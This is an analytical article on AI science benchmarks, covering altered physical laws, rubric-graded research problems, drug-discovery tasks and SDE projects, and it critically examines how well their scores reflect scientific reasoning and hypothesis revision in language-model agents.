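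The probe is hard to interpret because a list of relevant facts contains a decision about what is relevant, and making that decision is arguably part of reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the facts may have helped by narrowing the search, whether or not the model already knew them. The 13 points that Qwen gained are therefore an upper estimate of how many it had lost through missing knowledge. The probe also works only on questions that the tested model often gets wrong, so GPQA no longer suits the leading models.

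### Changing the laws

Researchers can also design a task so that the remembered answer is wrong. They usually do this with equation discovery, in which a model receives measurements and has to find the formula that describes them. Older test sets took their formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and a model could often write these down from the variable names.

*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 239 problems designed to prevent this. The answers to 111 of them are known formulas rearranged to solve for a different variable. For instance, the mean energy stored in a driven oscillator is *E* = ¼*mx*²(*ω*² + *ω*₀²), and the model might have to find the formula for the mass, *m* = 4*E*/[*x*²(*ω*² + *ω*₀²)]. The answers to the other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones, so a model that recites the textbook gets only part of the formula. A reaction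 rate might include the textbook term −*kA*, where *A* is a concentration, and an invented term such as *kA*²/(1 + *βA*⁴).

The best system in 2025, built on GPT-4o-mini, solved 31.5% of the rearranged problems. On the problems with invented terms, the best results ranged from 10% in physics to 28% in materials science.

The rearranged problems soon stopped being a reliable test of discovery from data. In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave them to newer models without any data, and GPT-4.1 solved 35%, more than the best earlier system had solved with data and a thousand model calls per problem. On the oscillator problem, o4-mini recalled the usual energy formula and rearranged it, which is sound deduction but involves no discovery from measurements.

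NewtonBench alters 12 physical laws, with nine versions of each, and places each version in three settings, from a direct measurement to a complex system, for a total of 324 tasks. The agent chooses inputs for a simulator, which returns the results, and has up to ten rounds of 20 measurements before it must submit a law. Every model scored zero when it had no data.

One of the simplest alterations is to gravity:

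textbook: *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²  altered: *F* = *G*′*m*₁*m*₂/*r*^1.5

Doubling the distance *r* divides the force by 4 under the textbook inverse-square law and by 2^1.5, or about 2.83, under the altered one. In one run, a model without extended reasoning measured the force between two masses at distances of 4 and 8. It got 3.337 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.180 × 10⁻⁵, a ratio of 2.83, but still submitted the inverse-square law.

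Zheng and colleagues argue that the model fell back on what it remembered because its arithmetic was too weak to extract the exponent from its data. With access to Python, GPT-4.1 tried 71 exponents on the same law and found 1.5. But Python did not always help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out without Python that an altered law of heat transfer contained an exponent of 2.5. In another run on this law, with Python, it tested a few whole-number exponents, rejected them all, and submitted the textbook formula, which its data had already ruled out. A recited law shows that the model fell back on memory, but the cause may be weak arithmetic or a lack of other ideas.

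GPT-5 found 72.9% of the laws in 2025, but only 29.9% in the hardest setting. The three models without extended reasoning all stayed below 10%. More recent scores come from smaller models. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports 66.5% for Muse-Glimmer-30B and 37.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. These scores rose to 72.1% and 53.0% with a scaffold that makes the model compare several hypotheses and track the evidence for each. The scaffold contains no physics, so the gains must come from better use of what the models already knew and measured. Newer models may also have an advantage unrelated to reasoning, because the list of altered laws has been public since October 2025.

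*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that NewtonBench gives the agent too much information, since the agent knows which variables matter and the altered laws resemble the originals. Its 22 simulated worlds include hidden particles, extra dimensions and forces that change over time, and half of the worlds are private. To pass a world, an agent must both predict how particles move and explain why. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% within five attempts, while GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%, respectively.

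Models that are often tested on altered physical laws might learn to expect an alteration. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a control for this. One of its 15 basic scenes follows ordinary physics, and each of the others changes one law.

Unlike these tests, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models already knew the original laws, using 118 formulas from current research. Before showing any data, the researchers gave each of 14 models five tries at writing each published formula from a list of its variables. All 14 models knew 11 of the formulas, and no model knew any of another 46. The models then experimented on simulators that ran altered versions of the formulas, such as a law of earthquake shaking with an extra term for energy lost over distance.

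For laws whose published formula every model knew, the models recovered at least that part of the altered law in 92% of cases, compared with 61% for laws whose formula none of them knew. They found the complete altered law in only 12–13% of cases in both groups. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how much light a solution absorbs, all 14 models recovered the familiar formula and none found the alteration. GPT-6 did best overall, finding 42% of the complete laws.

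Knowledge therefore seems to have helped with the old part of each law but not the new part. This is probably the clearest separation of knowledge from reasoning so far, though the formulas that every model knew may differ from the rest in other ways, such as simplicity. The average success rate was also so low that a modest benefit from knowledge would be hard to detect.

### Removing the names

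A tester can keep a scientific law unchanged but hide what its variables represent. Columns named "mass", "distance" and "force" are given meaningless labels, so the model has to find the relationship from the numbers. Causal Discovery Bench gives its variables random names. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) varies how much background knowledge the agent receives independently of the problem's difficulty.

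An advantage of this method is that the tester can run the same task with and without the names. The law and the simulator stay the same, so the difference in score estimates how much the names helped. It does not show whether the model used them to recall a formula or to make sensible decisions, such as not wasting a measurement on a negative mass.

A constant can also reveal which law a task uses. The constant in NewtonBench's gravity task is 6.674 × 10⁻⁵, which has the same leading digits as the real gravitational constant. A model that set all its inputs to 1 would get those digits in its first result, and might well recognise gravity whatever the columns were called.

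### Whether knowledge-free tests are fair tests of science

Scientists use what they know when they reason, so a test that removes knowledge also omits part of scientific reasoning. Critics of exam questions complain that they leave out the search for an explanation. A test with meaningless variables includes that search but removes most of the knowledge that guides it. Li and colleagues call such tasks "often artificial and domain-constrained". Shojaee and colleagues kept the variable names and a description of each problem because human scientists use such knowledge to form hypotheses.

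Knowing a related law can greatly narrow the search for a new one. Suppose a force depends on two masses and a distance, each raised to some power between −3 and 3 in steps of one half. Each exponent has 13 possible values, so there are 13³ = 2,197 possible formulas. Someone who starts from Newton's law and changes one exponent at a time has only 36 alternatives to check, including NewtonBench's *r*^1.5 law. A model that fails to search all 2,197 formulas without this knowledge may still be good at searching the 36 that a physicist would try.

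Altered laws can also penalise good judgement, since a student who finds that gravity weakens as *r*^1.5 ought to suspect the apparatus. NewtonBench tells the model that it is in a simulated universe, but some of its laws are strange even in that setting. One altered version of Fourier's law of heat conduction adds an area to a temperature difference, which a physicist would rule out before taking a measurement. Zheng and colleagues concede that some of the laws may be physically implausible and describe them as stress tests. Huang and colleagues screened their alterations for plausibility, but this gave them less control over what the model already knew, since it may have read about a plausible term elsewhere.

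The best argument for these tests is that discoveries tend to happen where existing knowledge is wrong or incomplete. Most of the BigTrak students first assumed that the number entered with the repeat key set how many times to repeat. The puzzle was informative largely because they had to give up this reasonable assumption.

The objection applies much more strongly to low scores than to high ones. A model that cannot find a law among meaningless variables may still do well in a field it knows, so its failure is weak evidence that it would be a poor researcher. A model that does find the law has shown that it can learn from measurements without help from memory, although it might still rely too heavily on textbook knowledge in a familiar field.

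## Questions drawn from real research, and whether they predict project results

Invented laws and meaningless variable names make a test harder to answer from memory, but also less like the problems scientists work on. Several groups have instead kept the exam format and asked working scientists to write questions from their own research. Such a test is still cheap to run, and a score on it should in principle be better evidence of research ability than a score on GPQA. Researchers can check this by giving the same models whole projects and comparing the results.

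### Research problems marked with a rubric

FrontierScience, which OpenAI released in December 2025, has two parts, Olympiad and Research. The public version contains 100 Olympiad questions written by former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads, and 60 Research problems written by doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and professors. Each Research problem is meant to resemble one piece of a real project, and the piece would take a specialist at least three to five hours.

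The Olympiad questions have short stored answers, while each Research problem has a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria worth ten points in total. GPT-5 awards the points as an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answer. An answer needs seven points to count as a success.

The share of the score that depends on knowledge varies a good deal from problem to problem. One chemistry problem asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel-containing dye affects its properties, and which method of synthesis makes the change possible. An answer earns one point for explaining why the traditional one-step synthesis gives chemists little control over those atoms. It earns another for describing a particular reaction involving thiolates, a class of sulfur compounds, and explaining how replacing sodium with potassium or caesium directs that reaction. The question never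 mentions thiolates, and the sample answer that OpenAI published lost this point. A chemist who had read the right paper would earn it easily, but others would have to work out the method themselves. The rubric for a problem about waves in a plasma mostly rewards equations that a solver can derive.

GPT-5.2 did best overall, with 77% on the Olympiad questions and 25% on the Research problems. The gap looks like the distance between exams and research, but part of it comes from the seven-point threshold. Suppose that every rubric had ten one-point criteria and that a model met each one independently with probability *p*. Its success rate would be the chance of meeting at least seven:

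P(success) = Σ C(10, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 7, 8, 9, 10

A model with *p* = 0.54 would succeed on about 25% of the problems, and one with *p* = 0.7 on 65%. This is only an illustration, because real criteria differ in difficulty and depend on one another. But it shows that a model that fails three-quarters of the problems may earn more than half of the points.

The selection of questions also lowers the scores. The question writers tested their drafts on OpenAI's internal models, then changed or discarded Olympiad questions that a model answered correctly and Research problems on which it scored highly. Wang and colleagues expect this to put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage in comparisons with others. GPT-5.2's score of 25% is also not an estimate of how often it would solve the problems a scientist ordinarily meets, because the selection removed the ones it was likely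 to solve. No specialists took the test, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

Scores on the Research problems have risen since. Wizwand's leaderboard, *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research*, lists 33.4% for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro in May 2026, with GPT-5.2 at 25.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 23.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 20%. LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* lists 38.3% for Meta's Muse Spark. With only 60 problems, the standard error of a score near 25% can be as large as 5.6 points, so the order of the three lower models is unreliable. These lists leave out the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced that model in September, reports no FrontierScience result.

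A Research problem has three of the four features of a decontextualised question, lacking only the single stored answer. It still stands alone, and the model cannot follow up on its answer. OpenAI acknowledges that the test does not cover inventing new hypotheses or working with real experimental systems.

### Tasks from drug discovery

LifeSciBench, which OpenAI released in June 2026, adds the messy source material of real work. Its 750 tasks come from 173 scientists with industry experience, and 53% of the tasks require the model to use at least one attached file or link, such as a figure, a table or a gene sequence. In one task, the model receives data from a slide of cervical cancer and must identify which targeted therapies look most promising for the patient. The grading rubrics average 25 criteria, and an answer needs 70% of the points to pass.

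According to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (June 2026), its specialised model GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of the tasks and the general-purpose GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with files or links, a difference that a text-only exam would not reveal. In September, OpenAI reported 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures may not be comparable with the June pass rates, because they come from a version called "Gold v1" and the measure is not named in OpenAI's table. GPT-Rosalind had already earned 57.6% of the available points in June, so if the new figures are also average shares of points, progress has been slight.

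The model still gets only one turn. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues let it browse the web but give it no clarification, correction or feedback, though they acknowledge that several turns would arguably be closer to real use. OpenAI likewise says that real research is iterative and that a good score does not directly measure research impact.

### Questions taken from projects

Song and colleagues argued that mastering isolated questions does not guarantee readiness for discovery. Their benchmark, Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE), can test part of that argument because it scores models on both research questions and projects that require the same skills.

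Specialists in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics started from research projects that interested them and split these into 43 scenarios, or kinds of task that recur in many projects. For instance, a search for new ways to make the malaria drug artemisinin involves predicting what a reaction will produce and working out a molecule's structure from its spectrum. The specialists then assembled 1,125 questions.

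Ten models from 2024 and 2025 answered the questions. The best scores were 0.71 in biology (Claude Opus 4.1), 0.60 in chemistry (Claude Sonnet 4.5), 0.75 in materials science (GPT-5), and 0.60 in physics (GPT-5). GPT-5 scored higher on GPQA Diamond, at 0.86. Song and colleagues take this gap as support for their argument.

The lower scores could also mean that the questions are harder, or hard in a way that has little to do with reasoning. Song and colleagues describe some scenarios as effectively intractable for human experts without tools, such as inferring the electronic state of a metal compound from its structure alone. Other questions require the model to rank molecules by properties that standard chemistry software calculates immediately. A chemist would run the software, so a model's wrong answers without it don't show that the model would delay a project. As with FrontierScience,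 there is no human baseline.

Some of the questions are similar to those in the older exams, and some of the chemistry items come from GPQA. Another 140 true-or-false questions ask whether a molecule carries an official hazard label for flammability or for toxicity when inhaled, which a researcher would look up. Guessing would score about 0.50 on these.

Differences in format also make scenarios harder to compare. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis (working backwards from a molecule to the ingredients for making it) but only 0.23 on deducing a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum. The sample retrosynthesis question has four options, so random guessing on such questions would score about 0.25. The NMR question requires the model to write out the whole structure in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text. But the NMR scoring gives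 partial credit for similar structures, so 0.23 is still a poor result, and a project that depended on reading spectra would probably suffer. An average chemistry score hides this weakness, which is a good reason to report scenarios separately.

Even the questions that most resemble laboratory work leave out its central decisions. In one, a team is making a porous aluminium compound and wants a high yield of large crystals. The question reports that:

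- the yield is below 15% under 120 °C and 80% at 140 °C;
- a 3:4 ratio of the organic ingredient to aluminium gives a 10% higher yield than 2:1;
- an equal mixture of formic acid and water doubles the crystal size, while a 4:1 mixture shrinks the crystals by 30%;
- running the reaction for longer than 72 hours changes nothing.

The model then picks one of five recipes, and the right one simply combines the best settings. By the time the question begins, somebody in the laboratory has already thought of varying the acid, decided which temperatures to try and noticed when more time stopped helping.

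### Scaling and shared errors

Song and colleagues also examined whether the usual ways of improving models worked on their questions. Reasoning at length before answering helped, as DeepSeek-R1, which does this, beat DeepSeek-V3.1 in all four fields. In checking whether a molecule meets four numerical limits that chemists use to screen possible drugs, accuracy rose from 0.65 with V3.1 to 1.00 with R1.

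Increasing reasoning effort further had a smaller effect. Raising GPT-5's effort from medium to high changed its score from 0.70 to 0.69 in biology, 0.74 to 0.75 in materials science, 0.58 to 0.60 in physics and 0.53 to 0.60 in chemistry. Larger versions of GPT-5 beat smaller ones in every field, but the full model was only marginally better than its predecessor, o3, and scored more than 0.075 lower in eight scenarios. Song and colleagues infer from these results that larger models and longer reasoning bring diminishing returns.

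The evidence for a plateau is weak. OpenAI released o3 and GPT-5 only four months apart, and a gain of seven points in chemistry is not negligible. Many scenarios have just 20 questions, so a difference of 0.075 equals 1.5 questions.

The finding about shared errors has stronger support. The leading models from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic tended to do well and badly on the same scenarios, and in chemistry and physics every pairwise correlation exceeded 0.8. The mix of question formats could explain these correlations, since any model will find a true-or-false question easier than writing out a molecule. The overlap on individual questions is better evidence. In a set of 22 questions about making porous metal compounds, all four models failed the same four, although they did fairly well on the set as a whole. If each model had independently missed 30% of the questions, all four would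 have missed any given question less than 1% of the time.

Song and colleagues suggest that the models share weaknesses because they were trained on similar data. Some questions may also be harder than the rest, which would lead even unrelated models to miss the same ones. If the stored answer is wrong, every capable model is marked wrong, as the audit of Humanity's Last Exam showed. Panel review of each question makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Whatever the cause, a laboratory would gain little on such questions by taking a majority vote among four companies' models.

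SDE-hard is a subset of 86 questions, two from each scenario, on which the top models made the most mistakes. All scores on it were below 0.12, largely because the questions were chosen this way. GPT-5 Pro, which cost twelve times as much as GPT-5, answered nine questions that the other four models all missed. Some of this advantage probably comes from the selection, because the other models had already failed these questions. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that extra reasoning had stopped improving results.

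### Running the projects

For the second level of SDE, Song and colleagues turned eight projects into searches. Most follow the same loop:

1. A program assembles a starting set of candidates, such as molecules, crystals or equations.
2. The language model sees some of them with their scores and proposes new ones.
3. A simulator, a formula or a table of past measurements scores the proposals.
4. The program keeps the best candidates and returns to step 2.

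Only four models were tested on the projects, because projects cost far more to run than questions. The table shows the five projects with complete figures for all four models.

| Project and measure | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-chat | Conventional methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis routes: target molecules solved | 53% | 53% | 42% | 49% | 26–83% |
| Drug-like molecules: search score for one protein target | 0.695 | 0.865 | 0.749 | 0.717 | 0.548–0.794 |
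| Crystals: stable, distinct and new structures | 55.3% | 39.0% | 48.3% | 44.4% | 3.3% |
| Gene editing: genes found that affect an immune signal | 83 | 83 | 74 | 50 | – |
| Equations: accuracy within the range of the data | 55.2% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 48.3% | 13.8% |

Some of these comparisons give the language models an advantage. In the crystal project, for example, the language model's search starts from known stable structures and modifies them, while the conventional method generates structures without starting from that set. The equation results are more convincing because the conventional program, PySR, also searches for equations and had a comparable computing budget. In that project, the language model proposes only the form of an equation, and an ordinary numerical routine fits the constants.

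The remaining projects concern protein sequences, metal complexes and the Ising model. An Ising model is a set of magnets that can each point up or down, and the task is to find the arrangement with the lowest energy. The conventional method found the exact minimum, so no language model could beat it. Song and colleagues nonetheless report that most models failed to beat it, and connect this with weak scores on questions about quantum information and condensed matter. DeepSeek-R1 reached the minimum but GPT-5 did not. GPT-5's failure is real, but the problem was very small, since 12 magnets have only 2¹² = 4,096 arrangements and a computer can check them all.

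### Where questions and projects disagree

The most surprising result involves transition-metal complexes, compounds in which smaller molecules called ligands surround a metal atom. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were all excellent at designing these complexes, even though no model was good at answering questions about them, on topics such as oxidation state and redox potential.

The task was to find the palladium complex with the highest polarisability, a measure of how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electrons. The 50 available ligands could form 1.37 million complexes. Each model started with 20 random examples and their calculated properties, then proposed ten new complexes per round and received the results. All three models found the best complex within about 100 proposals from each of five random starting sets. A hundred random picks would have about a 1 in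 13,700 chance of including it. GPT-5-chat, which does not reason at length, failed to find it from any of the five sets.

Song and colleagues conclude that a model can do without knowing precisely how structure determines properties if it can recognise which direction to search in. The result is less surprising given that polarisability is roughly the sum of contributions from a molecule's parts, so the model has to rank only 50 ligands, which is far easier than ranking 1.37 million complexes. Each complex has four places for ligands, so the 20 starting examples contain about 80 ligand positions, enough for about 40 of the 50 ligands to appear at least once. A model that noticed which ligands appeared in the high-scoring complexes would already have most of the information it needed, without knowing the oxidation state of palladium.

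The questions were also only loosely linked to the project. SDE ties the project to three scenarios. Two of them together contain only 18 questions, all on metal complexes, and models did badly on these. The third covers estimating the properties of ordinary molecules, which the top models did well. That skill may well be the one that matters for spotting a polarisable ligand. If so, the questions about ordinary molecules did predict the project's result, and the focus on the metal-complex questions was misplaced.

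Retrosynthesis shows the opposite pattern. The top models did well on the questions but solved only 42 to 53 of 100 target molecules in the project, while the best conventional program solved 83. GPT-4o, an older model that Song and colleagues added to this comparison, solved 60. Its lead of seven over GPT-5, which they emphasize, is only about one standard error with 100 targets and a single run per model. The models' shortfall against the conventional program is far too large to be due to chance.

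Part of the explanation is that a route has many steps. In the sample question, the model sees one molecule and has to identify which of four ways of taking it apart is a poor choice. A model that made the right decision 85% of the time would get five in a row right only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). The project also requires work that the questions don't test, because the model has to write each chemical transformation itself, keep an up-to-date list of the molecules still to be made, and end with ingredients that a laboratory can buy.

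Judging by the error counts, bookkeeping seems to have been a large part of the problem. Only 29% of GPT-5's proposed steps were valid. In 22% of its steps, the SMILES for a molecule it added to its list did not describe a possible molecule, compared with 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's more common mistake was updating the list incorrectly, which it did in 19% of its steps. Song and colleagues point out that GPT-5 can write valid SMILES in other settings but does worse when it has to use the format for describing a route.

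Another check rejected any transformation without an exact match in a database of reactions from patents. This affected 59% of GPT-5's steps. Some of those were surely bad chemistry, but a sensible reaction would also have failed if it was missing from the database or the model wrote it in a slightly different form. The program then tried to substitute a similar known reaction, so it also corrected some of the model's bad steps. The 53% solve rate therefore reflects the model and this software together, and it is hard to say how many routes an experienced chemist would have accepted.

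The two cases also use different standards of success. "Good at metal complexes" means the models found the optimum, while "bad at retrosynthesis" means they did worse than specialised programs that chemists have refined for years. A model with the same skill in both areas could look strong in the first project and weak in the second because only the second compares it with such programs.

### How much the selection rule does

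Song and colleagues describe their loop as a test of whether a model can carry evidence from round to round and decide "when to branch or abandon a line of inquiry". But in most of the projects, that choice is made by a program that discards low-scoring proposals. Under this rule, results will improve even if the model's proposals are poor, just as natural selection produces improvements from random mutations.

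In the protein project, Song and colleagues also ran the same search from the same starting sequences with random changes in place of the model's proposals, which gives an estimate of how much the model adds. On a scale where 1 is roughly the best known result, the random version averaged 0.751 over five tasks and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 0.871, so most of that score was available without a language model. The benefit came mainly from one task in which mutations interact strongly, where the models beat random changes by 60% to 104%. On two of the easier tasks, the models added little or no consistent benefit.

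The program used in the search for metal complexes applies no such rule. It shows the model every earlier complex, good or bad, in shuffled order, and leaves the model to work out what to try next. The models' success in this search is therefore the best evidence in SDE that they can learn from results during a project. The evidence would be stronger with a control in which the models received no feedback, because they may have known from the start to choose large ligands with many loosely held electrons.

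Most of these projects also test a narrower kind of inquiry than the BigTrak puzzle did. The students who worked on the robot's repeat key had to find a rule, and one surprising run could disprove the rule they believed in. In SDE, a "hypothesis" is usually a candidate, such as a particular protein, and the test is to calculate its score. A low score rules out that candidate but doesn't require the model to give up anything else. This is optimisation, a large and valuable part of applied science, but it can succeed without anyone explaining why the best candidate scored well.

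The equation project comes closer to a search for an explanation, although the model cannot choose what to measure. An equation can also score well by predicting accurately even if it is not the true one. For one oscillator, DeepSeek-R1 submitted a sum of nine forces with ten adjustable constants, and an equation that flexible can fit the data very well without being the law behind them.

### Predicting which model will do better

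All four models in SDE's projects are from 2025, so their results allow a comparison between models of similar strength. Most studies of the general factor lack such a comparison.

The best model varied by project. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best at drug-like molecules and worst at crystals, where GPT-5 led. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly lower than its rivals on the questions but finished in the top two in nearly all the projects where reasoning helped. This fits the critics' view that question scores poorly predict project results when the models are otherwise close.

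Four models are too few to establish whether question scores predict project results. Four models can finish in 24 orders, so a question score with no predictive value would still get the whole order right in one project out of 24. Several of the leads are also tiny. The percentages in the equation project are all multiples of 1/29, which suggests that there were 29 systems and that DeepSeek-R1 won by one system. Song and colleagues describe a positive correlation between question and project results, with striking exceptions, but don't quantify it. They also used only one search strategy and one set of prompts, and a different scaffold might well have changed the order.

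Results from September 2026 allow another comparison, with Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of command-line tasks. In OpenAI's table, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both score 93.7% on GPQA Diamond, but they score 52.6% and 30.0% on Terminal-Bench-Science, as one would expect if the exam is saturated. The research-based questions in LifeSciBench did no better at separating OpenAI's own models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol score within half a point of each other on LifeSciBench, but 64.6% and 22.4% on Terminal-Bench-Science.

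GPT-6 Astra does not necessarily reason about science three times as well. LifeSciBench covers only the life sciences, and Terminal-Bench-Science also rewards skill with a computer, which OpenAI lists among the new model's main improvements. GPT-6 Astra's lead is much smaller on GeneBench Pro, at 37.1% to 32.3%. That benchmark's predecessor, GeneBench, tested multi-stage analysis of noisy biological data.

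## Revising a hypothesis when the evidence goes against it

In most of SDE's projects, a program discarded the low-scoring candidates, so the model rarely had to decide that one of its own ideas was wrong. Other researchers have looked for that decision directly, and their results range from agents that almost never revise a hypothesis to agents that do so nearly perfectly. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as a revision.

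### Revision, refutation and another guess

An agent revises a hypothesis when evidence leads it to change its confidence in the hypothesis or replace it. For example, someone who suspects a blown fuse, finds the fuse intact and then suspects the wiring has revised a hypothesis. If they had switched to the wiring without checking the fuse, they would only have made another guess.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which confidence should change. If H is the hypothesis, R its only rival and E the result, then

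P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | R) P(R)]

Suppose a researcher gives H and R a probability of 0.5 each, then gets a result that had a probability of 0.2 if H is true and 0.8 if R is true. The probability of H falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 0.2. A second, independent result with the same probabilities would lower it to about 0.06. The ratio 0.2/0.8 is the Bayes factor, and each result multiplies the odds on H by its own Bayes factor.

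In the extreme case, the result has a probability of zero under H, so observing it refutes H and belief in H falls to zero, whatever it was before. This can happen in Wason's game, where a single triple can prove a guess wrong. Laboratory results are rarely so clear, because the instrument may be faulty or the sample impure. A scientist may be right to keep a hypothesis after one contrary result, but should be less confident in it.

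### Turning traces into graphs

The most discussed evidence that agents fail to revise their hypotheses comes from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026), which analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains. Four domains mainly require the agent to carry out a procedure: simulating molecules, building models of catalyst surfaces, training a program to predict material properties, and operating an atomic force microscope. Three require it to work out something hidden: the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the metal ions in a solution, or the layout of a resistor network. To identify the ions, for example, the agent has a small sample that careless tests will use up. It can add reagents, filter the mixture or hold some of it in a flame, and a simulator calculates what it would see. The eighth domain,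 planning the synthesis of a molecule, falls between these two groups.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Each ran in two simple scaffolds. In one, called ReAct, the model writes its thoughts and tool calls as a single text, and in the other it makes the calls through a structured interface. The best agents got nearly full marks on the guided versions of some procedures, but none reached 60% on the broadest ion and spectrum tasks.

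To study how agents reached their answers, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn a sample of the ReAct traces into graphs. It first labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments, then drew arrows between them, such as from a test to the evidence it produced or from a judgment to a hypothesis it contradicts. An arrow between two hypotheses is labelled "updates to" if the later one revises the earlier one in light of what happened in between, or "competes with" if they are alternatives still under consideration. A program then searched the graphs for patterns, such as a hypothesis that no test addresses.

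In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra and proposed an isopropyl ester. It then ran a tool that simulates the spectrum of a given structure. An isopropyl group has two identical CH₃ groups, so the simulation showed a signal from six hydrogens at 1.46 ppm (the unit of position in such a spectrum). The measured spectrum had a signal from only three hydrogens, at 1.43 ppm. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester". Soon afterwards, it said that simulations can have errors and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

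In the graph, an arrow marked "contradicts" runs from the agent's judgment to its hypothesis, but no "updates to" arrow leaves the hypothesis. The agent's excuse was also poor, because although a simulation can easily misplace a signal by a few hundredths of a ppm, the number of hydrogens comes from counting the atoms in the structure. If the hypothesis was true, the measured signal had a probability close to zero.

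### How often agents failed to revise

The table gives the share of traces that contain each pattern at least once.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the agent never used | 81% | 77% | 35% | 68% |
| No hypothesis revised in the whole trace | 57% | 78% | 82% | 71% |
| Revision driven by refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% | 26% |
| Contradiction left unrepaired | 23% | 24% | 8% | – |
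| Hypothesis that the agent never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% | 53% |

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that agents can produce results but do not reason scientifically. The figures for unused evidence support this less strongly than they seem to. A trace counts as having unused evidence if the agent ignored even one result, so longer traces are more likely to count. If an agent made 30 tool calls and ignored 5% of the results at random, 79% of its traces would contain at least one ignored result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of the three models but looks the worst on this measure, possibly because it made the most tool calls. The labelling rules also treat every tool response as evidence, including the reply to a routine step such as copying a file. Such replies are probably frequent in the procedural domains, where unused evidence was most common (82%, against 60% in the hypothesis-driven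 domains).

The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which the first hypothesis was right and needed no revision. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) cites it as the share of cases in which agents revised a belief after refutation, which would be a much worse result. The table suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than that, since it revised its hypothesis in 41% of its traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%. Some traces may count towards both figures, and neither figure includes contradictions that both the agent and the labelling model missed.

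Using a language model as the labeller raises a further problem. Three experts checked its work on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the labels, slightly more than they agreed with one another. But the main findings depend on absent arrows, and the experts seem to have judged only the labels present. The labeller was instructed to leave out an arrow if it was uncertain. It also read the traces in windows of 20 messages, so it could easily miss a result that the agent used much later. Both would make agents appear to ignore more evidence than they did. The paper's appendix is also inconsistent. Its detailed results match the headline figures, but one passage puts refutation-driven revision at 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o.

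An agent may also change its mind without writing this down. Takahara and Mizoguchi classified the steps of a planning agent built on GPT-5.5, a much newer model, as it investigated which crystal structures a simulator favours. Over three runs, 83% of the steps were tests and 0% were belief updates. When they gave the same model tools for recording its beliefs, updates regularly followed evidence. GPT-5.5 could evidently update a belief when the software prompted it to, so the 0% may largely reflect how little reason the first agent had to record updates.

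### Restarting agents from earlier runs

Ríos-García and colleagues also ran an experiment that does not depend on labels. They copied part of an earlier run into an agent's history and let the agent continue. In the ion and spectrum tasks, one or two steps from a successful run barely helped, and agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run. When they received nearly all of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or less, but in the machine-learning task it stayed at 40% or above.

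This is better evidence than the percentages for the claim that agents have trouble abandoning a mistaken line of reasoning. In the ion task, part of the effect may be due to a smaller sample, because the software used some of it up repeating the failed run's tests. That explanation does not apply to spectra, which an agent can reread any number of times.

Agents were also unreliable across repeated runs. In the ion and spectrum tasks, the chance that an agent would succeed on every run fell below 5% after four to six runs. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *p*ᵏ, which for *p* = 0.5 is 6% after four runs and 2% after six. A steep fall is therefore normal for any agent that is right about half the time, whatever the quality of its reasoning. The fall does rule out that agents always solved some tasks and never solved others, because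 then the chance would have stopped falling.

### Reasoning ability and the scaffold

Another part of the study asks why some agents did better than others. For each domain, Ríos-García and colleagues wrote one set of questions about facts and another about the inferences that the tasks require. They then estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assumes that

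P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly.

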